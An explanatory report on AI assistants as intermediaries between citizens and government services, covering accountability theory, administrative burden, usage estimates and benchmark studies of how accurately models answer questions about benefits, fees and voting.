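# AI Assistants Between Citizens and Public Institutions

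## Accountability and the intermediaries between citizens and the state

AI assistants, such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, are conversational products that answer questions and draft text. People sometimes use them to deal with the state, for example to find out whether they can claim a benefit, when a tax return is due, or how to word an appeal. An assistant used this way is an intermediary, meaning a person, firm or system that a citizen goes through to reach a public institution. Private companies run most of these assistants, and governments that offer their own tend to build them on a private company's model.

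An assistant that misstates the rules can keep a citizen from claiming a benefit. Guardian's Allowance, a British benefit for people raising a child whose parents have died, pays £22.95 a week, tax-free, on top of Child Benefit, according to the official guide, *Guardian's Allowance*. Suppose a grandmother who has taken in her orphaned grandson asks an assistant whether she qualifies. When the Open Data Institute, a London research organisation, tested a range of models on questions about public services, the answer from GPT-OSS-20B contained two false claims: that a carer qualifies only as the guardian of a child who has died, and that receiving other benefits for the child rules a claimant out. The second nearly reverses the rule, since a claimant must qualify for Child Benefit to get the allowance. If the grandmother believed this answer and didn't claim, she would go without about £1,190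 a year.

In *The CitizenQuery Benchmark*, Majithia, Shinde and colleagues (2026) tested eleven models on 22,066 pairs of questions and answers, which a language model had written from 2,781 pages of gov.uk, the British government's website. Nobody lost money over a wrong answer in the test, but they warn that for a real person the harm could be severe and would probably be invisible. If a wrong answer leads someone not to claim an allowance, the office that pays it has no claim to reject or review.

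Many people shaped that answer. Parliament set the conditions, officials apply them, and government writers explained them on a web page. Charities, journalists and forum users write about benefits too, and a model learns from whatever text its developer collected. OpenAI trained GPT-OSS-20B and released it for others to run, so another firm can build it into a product and instruct it on which sources to prefer. The person asking chose the wording and may have left out a relevant fact, such as a surviving parent.

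### What accountability requires

The term "accountability" needs a precise definition to be useful. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Mark Bovens complained that it had come to resemble "a dustbin filled with good intentions" and proposed a narrow definition. He defined accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a court, a parliament, an ombudsman, a regulator or the voters. The actor must explain and justify its conduct to the forum, which can ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences.

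The last element is essential because, for Bovens, an actor who cannot face consequences is merely supplying information. The consequences can be informal, such as bad publicity, and the forum need not impose them itself. Many ombudsmen cannot punish anyone, but parliament can put pressure on a minister after reading their findings. Transparency alone is therefore not enough for accountability. A company that publishes a report on its model's errors has been open about them, but it becomes accountable only when a particular body can question the report and consequences may follow.

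Under the definition, accountability for an AI answer depends on who must explain it, to whom, and with what consequence. On the official side of the Guardian's Allowance case, the arrangements are familiar. Civil servants report to a minister, the minister faces parliament, and courts can review what the department does. Accountability for the assistant's answers is less clear. The Open Data Institute questioned the models and judged them in public, which makes it a little like the interest groups and charities that Bovens lists under "social accountability". He doubted that such groups always amount to a full forum, because they often lack the power to impose consequences. A published benchmark also does not oblige a developer to reply.

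Another difficulty is that outsiders often cannot work out who contributed what to a bad result, which Bovens calls the problem of many hands. He describes four ways round it. A forum can hold the whole organisation, the person at the top or any one member accountable, or it can judge each individual by their own part. All four approaches assume a single organisation. The people behind an assistant's answer work for separate companies and public bodies with no common head, so a forum has to decide which organisation to pursue before it can use any of these approaches.

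### Why people need help at all

Intermediaries exist because dealing with the state is hard. *Administrative Burden* (Moynihan, Herd and Harvey, 2014) divides the difficulty into three kinds of cost. Learning costs are the effort of finding out that a programme exists, whether one is eligible and how to apply. Compliance costs are the burden of forms, documents and officials' demands. Psychological costs include stigma, stress and the loss of control over one's affairs. The grandmother would face all three, because she has to discover the allowance, prove her case and explain two deaths to strangers.

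These burdens keep people from receiving money they are legally entitled to. The same article collects American figures, mostly from the 2000s, showing that nearly everyone eligible for Social Security pensions received them, compared with about two thirds of those eligible for food stamps. Surveys on the Earned Income Tax Credit, a payment to low-paid workers, found that 43% of eligible people had never heard of it. Reminder letters from the tax authority raised take-up by 41% among people who had not claimed at first.

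Some burden is legitimate, since an office that pays benefits has to tell who is eligible. But Herd and Moynihan (2018) argue in *Administrative Burden* that politicians and officials construct burdens, sometimes on purpose, to restrict a programme they would rather not cut openly. In *Administrative Burden as a Mechanism of Inequality in Policy Implementation*, Herd, Hoynes and colleagues (2023) describe burdens as both a source and a consequence of inequality, with people who have the least time, money and schooling often facing the most paperwork.

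### Who helped before, and what kept them honest

Before the web, people took such questions to advice bureaux, in person or by telephone. Majithia and colleagues describe bureaux where civil servants gave the answers. A civil servant reports to a superior and, through the hierarchy, to a minister. Britain's Citizens Advice offices are charities, so their advisers are accountable to trustees and funders instead.

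Accountants who sell help with tax belong to professional bodies that write binding codes, and a panel of peers can discipline a member who breaks one. Companies that sell tax software are outside that system, and their interests can conflict with their customers'. Herd and Moynihan describe burdens for taxpayers as "business opportunities for tax preparers". The American tax authority could calculate the bill itself for an estimated 40% of taxpayers, who would then only have to agree or object. Intuit, which makes TurboTax, spent heavily to stop this, including $13 million on federal lobbying.

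In Kenya, cybercafé staff often help people use government services online. The government has put about 5,000 services on a platform called eCitizen, and Raman (2023) found in *The eCitizen Story in Kenya* that café staff log into customers' accounts and file requests for a fee. Customers hand over identity numbers and passwords, which is risky, but two things limit the danger. People choose cafés recommended by neighbours, co-workers or fellow churchgoers, and the platform sends a one-time code to confirm a login, so a clerk who remembers a password cannot easily use it later. Raman's evidence comes from interviews in Nairobi, which are too few to show how often staff abuse customers' trust.

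Local brokers in Indian slums help residents get services from the state, usually in return for political support. Competition between brokers restrains them. In *How Clients Select Brokers*, Auerbach and Thachil (2018) show that several slum leaders may compete for the same following, contrary to the common assumption that poor voters are stuck with one broker. *Clients and Communities* (2015), which draws on fieldwork and a household survey, finds that where many party workers compete, their rivalry produces some accountability and more development.

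Some citizens still rely on intermediaries to deal with the state, although online government was supposed to make them unnecessary. In Chile, where the state counts 89% of its procedures as digital, *The Missing Link* (Toro-Maureira, Olivares and colleagues, 2025) used a national survey to identify five kinds of helper: family members, peers, politicians, officials and community leaders. *Broker bureaucracies* (Hoefsloot, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) calls such intermediaries the "subsidiary offices of the digitalizing state".

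Much of what restrained these helpers depended on their closeness to the people they served, or at least on results those people could see. A Nairobi customer can go back to the café and complain, or warn the congregation. A slum resident can see whether the drain was ever built. Users can switch AI assistants much as residents can choose between brokers, but switching holds no one accountable if users cannot tell a wrong answer from a right one.

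### How an assistant produces an answer

An assistant runs on a language model, a program that writes by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text. Its developer trains it on an enormous body of writing, adjusting billions of numbers to make its predictions more accurate, and then trains it further to respond usefully to requests. After that, the numbers stay fixed until the developer releases a new version. A model that answers from training alone can describe a benefit fluently but give last year's rate, or misstate a rule that few websites discuss.

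With retrieval, software looks up relevant documents when a user asks a question and gives them to the model, which bases its answer on them. The Government Digital Service's *GOV.UK Chat*, the public record of a British government assistant's 2025 pilot, describes the steps in unusual detail. The team starts with more than 700,000 pages of gov.uk and filters out those that are likely to hold personal data or are otherwise unsuitable, which leaves about 100,000. Software splits these by heading into roughly 700,000 passages. A second, specialised model converts each passage into a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar numbers.

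The system rejects a user's question if it contains something like an email address or a card number. Otherwise, a language model sorts the question by type. The system then converts the question into numbers, finds the passages whose numbers are closest, and gives them to the language model, which writes the answer. A further check screens the wording before the user sees the answer with links to the pages.

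This makes errors less likely, but the search can still fetch the wrong passage, and the model can misstate the right one. The team also instructs the model to ignore what it learned in training, but that instruction may not always work.

### Three arrangements

These systems combine the same parts in different ways, and it matters a great deal who controls each part. In the most familiar arrangement, a private assistant uses official pages, as when someone asks ChatGPT about a benefit or reads the AI summary above search results. The responsible department can rewrite its own page, but the company decides whether its product fetches that page, what other sources it uses and how it combines them. The Open Data Institute found that models do not reliably prioritise official information unless someone configures them to.

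A government can instead run the assistant itself and buy in the model, as the UK does with GOV.UK Chat. The Government Digital Service owns the system and names the director responsible, Anthropic supplies the model and gave engineering advice, and Amazon hosts the system. In the weeks after a quiet release on 26 March 2026, the Government Digital Service (2026) counted more than 7,800 users and 15,000 questions. This arrangement gives citizens a public body to question, but its record of the pilot offers no route of appeal, on the ground that the tool makes no decisions. The consumer organisation Which? warns that anyone who acts on a wrong answer from the chatbot still owes any tax due and could also be fined.

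In the remaining arrangement, the citizen is represented by an agent, an assistant that also takes actions such as opening websites, filling in forms or sending messages. Its mistakes can go further than bad advice, because a wrong entry may become part of somebody's claim. Failures can also be hard to spot. When a website blocks an agent, the user is not told and sees only an unfinished task, according to *RADAR*, a World Bank study of how well AI systems can read and reach public services (Jordan, Peixoto and Ramos-Maqueda, 2026). Governments can also run agents, and Ukraine is building one into its services platform, Diia.

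### Two expectations

Some expect AI assistants to open the state to people it had shut out. Schmitz, Hammond and Chan (2026), in *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services*, match each administrative burden to something an agent can do, from putting rules into plain language to chasing a late reply. Zu (2026), in *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence*, argues that people bring language models questions they might otherwise have typed into a search engine, looked up on an agency's website or put to another person, as well as some they would not have asked anywhere. The last group matters most. There is good evidence that help works. Herd and Moynihan report an experiment in which helping families fill in the American student-aid form raised college enrolment by 29%. But people gave that help, and it is not yet known how much of the effect would remain if software gave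 it.

The opposite expectation is that assistants will move a public function out of public control. Telling citizens what the law allows them is part of governing. If a few companies provide most of this information, they can change its sources and wording with an update that no parliament sees. A fault in a popular model can also mislead everyone who asks, while a careless café clerk misleads only the customers of one café. Intuit's lobbying shows that a firm that profits from a burden on citizens may fight to keep it. Public services may also suffer. Citizens who can get around a bad service may stop pressing for a better one, choosing what the economist Albert Hirschman called exit over voice. Requests that take little effort to make may also overwhelm the offices that receive them, which Schmitz and colleagues call agentic flooding.

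Much of the disagreement depends on what people would have done without the assistant. An assistant that is usually right helps a carer who had never heard of Guardian's Allowance, but its mistakes harm a carer who would otherwise have read the official page. Neither she nor the office that pays the allowance is likely to find out.

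## How many people reach public institutions through AI assistants

Nobody has counted the people who use AI assistants to deal with the state. AI companies hold the records of these conversations, and a public body sees a user only if that person visits its website, calls its helpline or sends in a form. Estimates therefore rest on samples of conversations, opinion surveys and website traffic. They suggest that a small share of the questions people ask assistants are about government, though assistants have so many users that this can still be a very large number.

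### What people ask Google

The largest sample comes from Google. *Google's AI & Economy ATLAS v1.0* (Iscenko, Strand and colleagues, 2026) covers 14.65 million interactions from two weeks in April 2026. The interactions came from the Gemini app, AI Mode (a conversational version of Google Search) and the interface developers use to build on Gemini. Software removed identifying details, summarised each conversation, grouped similar summaries into clusters and discarded any cluster with fewer than ten users. A Gemini model then matched each cluster to an activity. For questions unrelated to work, the activities came from the American Time Use Survey, in which people record how they spend a full day.

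This allowed the researchers to compare what Americans ask about with how they spend their time. The survey's category for government services and civic obligations covers things such as licences, taxes, fines, voting and jury duty. Its share of Americans' non-work conversations was almost twenty times its share of their time outside work and sleep. Professional and personal care services, which include doctors, lawyers and banks, had the next highest ratio, at a little over seven.

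The ratio is high because people spend so little time on official business, not because government makes up a large share of conversations. Leisure, education, work, household activities, personal care, shopping, professional services and travel make up about 93% of conversations worldwide, which leaves 7% for government, sport, phone calls and everything else. If government accounted for 1% of American conversations, a ratio of twenty would mean that it took up 0.05% of people's free waking time, or about 20 seconds in a twelve-hour day.

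A category this small is also sensitive to classification errors. If the classifier wrongly labelled just one in two hundred of the other conversations as government, a true share of 1% would look like about 1.5%. On artificial test conversations, it put only 73% of non-work clusters in the right broad category, though human reviewers judged 98% of its broad labels on real clusters reasonable.

*4 ways Gemini makes administrative chores quick and easy*, a post on Google's blog (Armstrong, 2026), reports that 40% of conversations within the category concern licences, fines, fees and taxes. Another 26% concern civic matters such as voting and jury duty, 16.5% government services, and 15.4% social services, which would include a question about Guardian's Allowance. Armstrong presents these as shares of people, but the study counted conversations, so someone who has ten conversations about the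 same tax return counts ten times.

About half of the government conversations took place outside nine to five on weekdays. That could matter a lot to someone who cannot phone an office from work. But weekday office hours are only 40 of the roughly 112 hours that people are awake each week, so the questions are still concentrated in the working day. The study also cannot show what people would otherwise have done. As Search Engine Journal's *Google Data Compares Gemini & AI Mode Use Against Daily Life* points out, a licensing question asked at eleven at night might have become an ordinary search, waited until morning or gone unanswered.

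The sample leaves out AI Overviews, the AI summaries that Google places above its search results. Google says they reach more than 2.5 billion people, compared with about a billion each for AI Mode and the Gemini app. Many people probably see official information in these summaries without choosing to consult an assistant.

### Conversations open to outside researchers

Google's data is closed to outsiders, so Zu used 4.30 million conversations from three public collections, dating from 2023 to 2025. About 3.2 million come from WildChat, whose users got access to ChatGPT models after agreeing that researchers could release what they typed. Nearly a million come from LMSYS-Chat, which drew mostly on a website where visitors compare models. The remaining 129,000 come from ShareChat, which contains conversations that people published through share links.

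Two language models labelled the users' messages under the same instructions. The definition of "political" was broad and included questions about how a benefit works and requests for help with a complaint to an agency. By that definition, 3.9% of conversations were political. In WildChat, the figure was 3.3%, and about 18.7% of those political conversations concerned government services. That was about the same share as policy and legislation, and far more than elections, at 4.8%. Government services therefore made up roughly 0.6% of all WildChat conversations, or one in 160.

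Most of the political use was practical. Across the three collections, 64.7% of political messages asked for information or an explanation, 13% involved drafting, and 11.8% involved summarising, translating or otherwise processing a document. Only 9.4% expressed an opinion or argued a case. Explicit requests for help with an agency or a legal problem, together with mobilisation and party organising, made up just over 1%. That figure understates how much people use assistants to deal with public offices, because someone who asks what an official letter means would normally count as seeking information.

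Political content appeared in 2.6% of WildChat conversations with a single user message and in 12.4% of those with eleven or more. Zu takes this as a sign that people are working through problems, such as revising an appeal, instead of looking up single facts. That is plausible, but a conversation counts as political if it contains even one political message, so longer conversations have more chances to qualify.

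The labels are approximate. When human coders checked 3,000 messages, they disagreed with 23% of the model's "political" labels and chose the same topic as the model only 61% of the time. A bigger problem is that the collections are not representative samples of users. WildChat excludes anyone who would not let researchers publish their conversations, and those people may well include some with tax debts or disputed benefit claims. Visitors to a model-comparison site often come to try out the models. People who share a link choose what others will see, so ShareChat is much more political (18.7% of its conversations) and more opinionated.

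The differences between regions have the same weakness. In WildChat, the political share was 5.8% in sub-Saharan Africa and 2.3% in North America. Zu allows that people in sub-Saharan Africa may be using AI because official information is harder to get, but also that the few who reached the service may have been unusually interested in politics. The collections are therefore better evidence of how people use assistants for public business than of how many people do so.

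### What surveys add

Most surveys measure how many people use AI in general, not how many use it to reach public institutions. *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (Government Digital Service, 2026) cites figures from Ofcom, the British communications regulator, showing that 54% of adults say they use AI tools, up from 31% a year earlier, and that 75% of online adults read AI search summaries at least sometimes. Ofcom also counted 1.8 billion British visits to ChatGPT in the first eight months of 2025, up from 368 million in the same months of 2024, according to *UK Users Are Turning to AI Search* (ICTbusiness). In the United States, about half of adults use chatbots and 60% read AI Overviews, according to *AI Chatbot Use Hits 49%, But Skepticism Stays High* (Southern, 2026).

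In an Australian survey, 21% of citizens said they had used generative AI to find information about government services. The figure was 29% among people who used AI every day, so most daily users had not used it for this purpose. Jordan and colleagues cite these figures from a 2025 report by the consultancy Publicis Sapient.

In October 2026, shortly before the midterms, the Pew Research Center, an American polling institute, asked about the use of chatbots for election information. *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (Van Green, 2026) reports that 8% of American adults were using them for this purpose, or roughly one in six chatbot users. Most of the 8% had looked for information about candidates or issues.

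### What a department can see

Departments can measure visits to their own websites. The Government Digital Service's *How people used GOV.UK in 2025* (2026) reports a billion visits that year, about two thirds of them from search engines. The true total is probably higher, because the count covers only people who accept analytics cookies. The Service also reports a "noticeable increase" in visits from AI websites, with ChatGPT sending the most, but gives no figure.

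Leary (2025), at Britain's Department for Business and Trade, reports in *How AI-ready content can boost policy effectiveness* that visits to GOV.UK from ChatGPT grew by 346% between January and September 2025, to about four and a half times their starting level. Without a starting figure, we can't tell whether that is many visits. Leary also estimates, without explaining the calculation, that 3.4 million ChatGPT sessions in 2025 involved the department's content. If each session had led to a visit, those visits would make up about a third of one per cent of GOV.UK's traffic that year. But the department is one of many on the site, and some sessions may have used its content without sending anyone there.

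Referral figures miss most of the relevant AI use. They record ChatGPT as the source of a visit to GOV.UK only when someone follows a link, so they leave out people who read the answer and go no further. A click from an AI Overview would normally count as search traffic because it starts on Google's results page.

In a Dutch study by the research firm GfK, people who used AI tools visited fewer government websites, and the drop was largest among those aged 13 to 24. But total visits to government sites were still rising slightly, mainly because of older people on laptops and desktop computers, according to SIDN's *AI and government websites*. SIDN, which runs the Netherlands' .nl domain, commissioned the study and describes the link with AI use as a correlation. Younger and older people may also differ in how much business they have with the government, not only in how they look things up.

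### Reading the summary and stopping there

The best-known evidence on clicks comes from a Pew study. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026) tracked the browsing of 900 American adults, with their consent, through March 2025. They made 91,121 visits to Google results pages, and about 18% of the searches produced an AI summary, which Google calls an AI Overview. People clicked an ordinary result on 15% of visits to pages without a summary and on 8% of visits to pages with one. They clicked a source cited in the summary on 1% of visits to pages that had one. They stopped browsing altogether after 26% of visits to pages with a summary, compared with 16% of visits to pages without one.

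The summaries may not have caused these differences. Google tends to show them for longer searches and for questions, and a question with a short answer may need no click even without a summary. The differences remained when the researchers accounted for the length and wording of the search and for each person's habits, but they make no causal claim. They collected the results pages in April, some weeks after the searches, so they had to infer which users had seen a summary.

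*Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) cites a randomised experiment with real users, which gives better evidence of causation. In that experiment, the summaries cut clicks on ordinary results by 38% and increased searches without any click by 33%. A newer analysis by the research firm SparkToro, reported in the UCLA Anderson Review, found that as much as 68% of American Google searches in the first four months of 2026 ended without a click through to a public website. That figure covers searches with and without a summary, so it cannot show how much of the total the summaries explain. It also can't be read as a continuation of Pew's percentages, because Pew counted every visit to a results page, including those where people searched again.

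Jordan and colleagues note that American .gov sites supplied 6% of the sources in the Google AI summaries that Pew examined, compared with 2% in standard search results. Google's summaries therefore draw on official pages fairly often, but hardly anyone goes on to read those pages.

### What goes missing with the visit

In *When AI answers the question, what happens to the user journey?* (2026), a design team at England's Department for Education reports that its pages were appearing more often in AI search while visits had flattened or dipped. The team gives no figures, and visits can fall for many reasons, but the pattern fits the experiment on clicks.

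The team worries more about incomplete answers than wrong ones. It designs a service as a sequence of steps, with warnings, conditions and what to do next, because many users don't know what to ask for. A teenager leaving school may never have heard of T Levels, which are vocational qualifications, and a young person who has been in care may not know that extra support exists. They can come across these things by accident on a well-designed page. The team argues that an assistant answers only the question asked and leaves out the surrounding information.

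This argument is strongest for people with vague questions, and it partly depends on how assistants behave. An assistant could ask a school-leaver about their interests and then suggest an apprenticeship. The team had not tested its services through AI systems when it wrote, so it could not say how often the safeguards disappeared.

A reader, Robin Hayden, offered a different explanation in the comments, suggesting that visits may have fallen because people wanted the information without the journey through the website, which can feel like an obstacle to someone in a hurry. Hayden proposed that GOV.UK give short answers itself and mention other things a person might need to consider. Another commenter, Mark Edwards, agreed that people wanted short answers but thought the difficulty was keeping them safe.

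Hayden may be right about what people want, but the experiment on AI Overviews offers only limited support. Users clicked less but reported no greater satisfaction, though getting an equally satisfying answer with less effort is still a gain. But satisfaction is a poor test of the department's worry, since a person who never learns of an entitlement has no reason to feel dissatisfied.

Leary takes a more relaxed view than the education team and treats assistants as another channel through which official information reaches the public. Leary advises the department to keep its pages current and organise them around the questions people ask. The advice is sensible, but officials still have to do some of the work themselves. Leary mentions that businesses have begun asking the department's trade advisers to check whether an AI summary is correct.

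Public bodies also lose information about what people need. Leary's content designers decide what to write using search data, page statistics and calls to helplines, all of which depend on people coming to government directly. When the state runs the assistant, it can still learn from the questions. The Government Digital Service knows that early users of GOV.UK Chat asked most about tax, driving and transport, and benefits. When people ask Gemini the same questions, Google holds the record and decides what to publish and in how much detail.

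The people who explain the rules may learn that an AI tool gives confusing answers only if they check. Another commenter on the education team's post, who works for a charity, tested some AI tools on common questions about eligibility for a new allowance. The answers confusingly mixed the charity's own text with pieces from other sources. One tool advised her to check with an expert organisation and named her own charity.

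## How an assistant answers a question about a public service, and where errors enter

*How we're preventing AI misinformation at DBT*, by Di Tunno and Starr (2026) of Britain's Department for Business and Trade, describes an AI summary on Google that gave the cost of setting up a small charity as £13 online or £40 by post. The fees had been £100 and £124 since 1 February 2026. The paper traces the error to an old GOV.UK page that nobody maintained, which the summary drew on even though the main page on registering a company was up to date.

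### From question to answer

The system first has to work out what the person means. The £100 fee is for registering a company, but a small charity doesn't have to be a company, and Scotland and Northern Ireland have their own charity regulators. An assistant can ask about these details or guess, and a wrong guess produces an answer that is correct for someone in a different situation. Assistants can easily get location wrong. *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides* (Schaul and Duncan, 2026) reports a Washington Post test in which six chatbots produced more than 3,000 guides for addresses in every US county. The chatbots did not give the address's congressional district 48% of the time, and ChatGPT's guide for a Missouri address included a Senate race that wasn't on the ballot.

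Next, some products always search, while others leave the choice to the model. Without a search, a model whose training ended before the company fee rose would probably give the old fee.

If the assistant does search, software turns the question into one or more queries and picks a few pages. In the charity case, the word "charity" apparently led the search away from the main page, which is about companies, to one that almost nobody visited. Such pages used to do little harm because few people found them, but AI search reaches them and, as Leary warns, cannot necessarily tell whether they are current.

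The model then reads the pages, or passages that software has extracted from them. It can miss a condition that sits under another heading or misread a rule that is clearly stated. In *CIVI*, Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.4 an Australian government page on the Child Care Subsidy. Secondary-school children who need supervision can qualify if they are 13 or under, or 14 to 18 with a disability. The model quoted this rule correctly but chose an option that covered everyone from 13 to 18 who needs supervision, which would include a 16-year-old without a disability.

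When writing the answer, the model leaves some information out and may fill gaps from its training. The answer can sound equally confident whether or not it has filled gaps this way, and the charity summary stated the old prices as fact. Finally, the assistant may add links, which help only if they lead to the right page and the reader opens them. A link to GOV.UK would have falsely reassured readers in this case, because the outdated page was on GOV.UK.

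### What models know without searching

CitizenQuery-UK, the benchmark by Majithia and colleagues, tests models that answer from training alone. Qwen 2.5 72B wrote the questions and reference answers for imaginary people of different ages, regions, incomes and levels of education, in a style based on posts from Reddit and other forums. Seven models answered 7,355 of the 22,066 questions, and four ChatGPT models answered a sample of 500.

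A small classifier first sets aside refusals to answer. Llama 3.1 8B, a fairly small language model, then splits each remaining answer into separate claims, as it has already done with the reference answer. For example, "The allowance is tax-free and pays £22.95 a week" contains two claims. Llama compares each claim with the facts in the reference answer and marks it as supported or unsupported.

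The score depends on three counts. K is the number of facts in the reference answer, N is the number of claims in the model's answer, and S is the number of those claims that the reference supports.

Precision = S ÷ N

Recall = S ÷ K, with a maximum of 1

F1@K = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of the answer's claims that the reference supports, and recall is meant to show how much of the reference the answer covers. F1@K is low if either is low. Suppose the reference answer on Guardian's Allowance contains 6 facts, and an assistant makes 10 claims, 5 of them supported. Precision is 5 ÷ 10, or 0.5, recall is 5 ÷ 6, or 0.83, and F1@K is 0.63. The other 5 claims may still be true, because a claim counts as unsupported if it is missing from the reference.

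| Model | Median F1@K | Mean F1@K | Standard deviation | Average extra claims | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.18 | 16.6 | 0.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.22 | 6.7 | 0.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.92 | 0.84 | 0.23 | 8.4 | 0.7% |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.25 | 6.6 | 0.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.23 | 5.4 | 0.8% |
| ChatGPT 5.2 | 0.96 | 0.81 | 0.33 | 14.2 | 0.2% |
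| ChatGPT o3 | 0.96 | 0.81 | 0.33 | 14.0 | 0.2% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.93 | 0.80 | 0.31 | 11.8 | 0.2% |
| ChatGPT 4.1 | 0.94 | 0.79 | 0.32 | 7.5 | 0.6% |
| ChatGPT 4o | 0.93 | 0.79 | 0.32 | 8.5 | 0.4% |
| Kimi K2 | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.27 | 5.7 | 1.4% |

Most answers scored well, but some scored very badly. ChatGPT 5.2 had a median score of 0.96 but a mean of only 0.81. A model that scored 0.95 on 85% of questions and zero on the rest would have almost the same mean and spread, though the real scores may be less extreme. Someone reading a single fluent answer cannot tell whether it is one of the bad ones.

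The models almost never declined to answer. Only Kimi K2's refusal rate was clearly above the classifier's error rate of about 0.7%. On average, the models made between 5 and 17 more claims per answer than the reference did. When shown three sample answers, six models gave shorter answers, and five of those six scored lower. The Open Data Institute takes this as a sign that models don't put gov.uk information first when they have to be concise. But the drops were small, between 0.006 and 0.045, and the scoring formula may explain them, since recall rises with the number of supported claims and a shorter answer is likely to contain fewer.

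More seriously, the formula counts supported claims rather than the different facts they cover. An answer that stated one of the six reference facts in six different ways and left out the other five could still get full marks. The benchmark can therefore miss the incomplete answers that worry the design team at the Department for Education.

Llama also seems to be a lenient judge. If a reference answer has 6 facts, a Claude 4.5 Haiku answer with the average surplus would make about 23 claims. To give Claude its median score, Llama would have to count about 20 of them as supported by those 6 facts. Some claims may be restatements, but 20 is a lot. However, the team compared a sample of 100 outputs with human judgments and found close agreement. Llama was also one of the models tested, and it ranked third by mean score, ahead of ChatGPT 5.2. Majithia and colleagues warn that it may have favoured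 its own answers.

The synthetic questions are probably easier than real ones, because Qwen wrote each from a gov.uk page that contains the answer. A real grandmother might ask about two benefits at once, or forget to mention that her grandson's father is alive. Qwen also wrote the reference answers, and people checked only 100 of the question-answer pairs. Those answers will go out of date as the rules change.

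### When the assistant can search

Many assistants can now search, which may help them find current rules but also adds ways to fail. Liu and colleagues tested ten models with a search tool on 4,097 questions from 576 government web pages in Canada, the United States and Australia. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the questions, and two people with experience of AI in the public sector checked each one. Every question had eight options, and a model had to choose all the correct ones and no others.

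Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest, at 78.3%, and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored lowest, at 45.5%. Five volunteers with a search engine and unlimited time averaged 92.7% on 150 of the questions, compared with Gemini's 77.3% on the same set. The human score is probably higher than an ordinary user's would be, because the researchers recruited the volunteers through personal contacts and most people looking up a rule don't have unlimited time. Developers have since released newer models.

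The models' average score fell from 65.6% on national questions to 56.7% on local ones. Gemini 3 Flash used search on 13.5% of the questions and DeepSeek V3.2 on nearly all of them, yet Gemini was more accurate, at 62.4% against 51.1%. Search still raised the models' scores by an average of 10 points. Giving a model the top three results of a single search added less than one point, so much of the benefit seems to come from letting the model choose and refine its own queries.

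To find out why answers were wrong, the researchers asked each failed question again, with search turned off and the correct page provided. If the model still failed, they classified the error as a comprehension failure. Otherwise, they checked the log of its first attempt. On average, the model had not searched in 34.5% of failures, and had searched without retrieving the correct page in 37.6%. In roughly another quarter, it had retrieved the page but still answered wrongly. When given only the correct page, each model failed again on only 2% to 5% of the questions it had first got wrong.

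Finding the right page therefore seems to be a bigger obstacle than understanding it. But a model that succeeds when given the page might not have found it by searching. The method also counts only one page as correct for each question, even if another official page has the same information.

Official links were a poor guide to a model's accuracy. On an average question, between 63% and 71% of a model's links led to suitable government sites. GPT-5.4-mini was in the top group for links but seventh for accuracy, while Gemini 3.1 Pro was first for accuracy but in the lower group for links.

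### Vetted documents or the open web

An assistant that searches the whole web can answer more questions than one limited to vetted documents, but it may rely on worse sources. *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (Einarsson, Einarsson and colleagues, 2026) examines this trade-off in the period before Iceland's August 2026 referendum on resuming talks to join the European Union. A state-funded information service run by the University of Iceland was about to reopen with an AI assistant. Google's Gemini answered 287 questions written by an AI model twice, once from about 670 of the service's own articles and once from the web. Five social science students who knew the subject reviewed most of the answers.

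The web version answered 91.5% of questions and the article-based version 48.5%, partly because the articles dated from 2011 to 2013. When the articles did not cover a question, the assistant usually said it lacked the information. This was scored as a failure, but it may serve a voter better than a guess. On the questions each version answered, the two were about equally accurate, and reviewers judged more of the article-based answers fit to publish with minor edits.

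Reviewers objected to at least one source in 35% of the web answers and 6% of the answers based on vetted articles. These rates are not comparable, because reviewers could mark a web page as untrustworthy or irrelevant but a vetted article only as outdated. Few answers had a second reviewer, so most of the objections reflect one person's judgment. Still, web answers with a questionable source were about as well written and relevant as the other web answers, so readers would have had little reason to suspect them.

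Telling the model which websites to trust raised the share of citations to those sites only from 12% to 21%. Less visible choices may matter as much. The original web answers never cited RÚV, Iceland's public broadcaster, but in a nearly identical setup a few days apart, the same model cited it 50 times, with or without the list of trusted sites. The main difference was the format in which the model had to list its sources, which a user would never see.

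GOV.UK Chat makes a similar trade by searching only the government's own pages.

### Official links in 166 countries

Outside the richest countries, an assistant may have trouble finding the right official page. In the RADAR study, Jordan and colleagues asked four models about 20 services, such as renewing an identity card or contesting a tax bill, in each of 166 countries. Each conversation was in English and began with a simple request, followed by questions about a website and a detail such as how long the process takes. Two models graded the answers out of ten, with up to three points each for specific guidance, depth and verifiable official sources, and up to one for openness about uncertainty.

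Countries averaged about 7.8, well above their scores for whether agents could reach a service. But RADAR measures whether a reader could check an answer against an official source, not whether the answer is correct, so a wrong answer with a convincing official link could score higher than a correct answer without a link. The researchers did not measure correctness because finding the correct answer for 20 services in 166 countries would have taken more work than they could do.

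Answers scored 2.04 out of 3 for verifiable sources in high-income countries and 1.04 in low-income ones. No other part of the score differed by more than 0.4. People in poorer countries can therefore expect answers that are about as detailed, but the official link is more likely to be wrong or dead. The gap in overall score between rich and poor countries was largest for booking a doctor's appointment, at 2.9 points, and much smaller for filing income tax, at 1.2. The paper suggests this is because tax procedures are more standardised and better documented.

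The researchers told each model where the user lived, so the scores do not measure how often an assistant would assume the wrong country. The two judges ranked countries almost identically, but their scores were within a point of each other on only 48% of individual answers. The results are therefore better for comparing countries than for judging any one answer.

### A test on voters' questions

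Before the American midterm elections in November 2026, researchers tested seven AI products, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Google's AI Overviews, on voters' real questions. The non-profit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned the test, and McQue (2026) reported the results for NPR, the American public radio network, in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*. In October, 13.9% of answers about the practicalities of voting were wrong or outdated. In 5.9%, the errors could have misled a voter, for example into missing a deadline.

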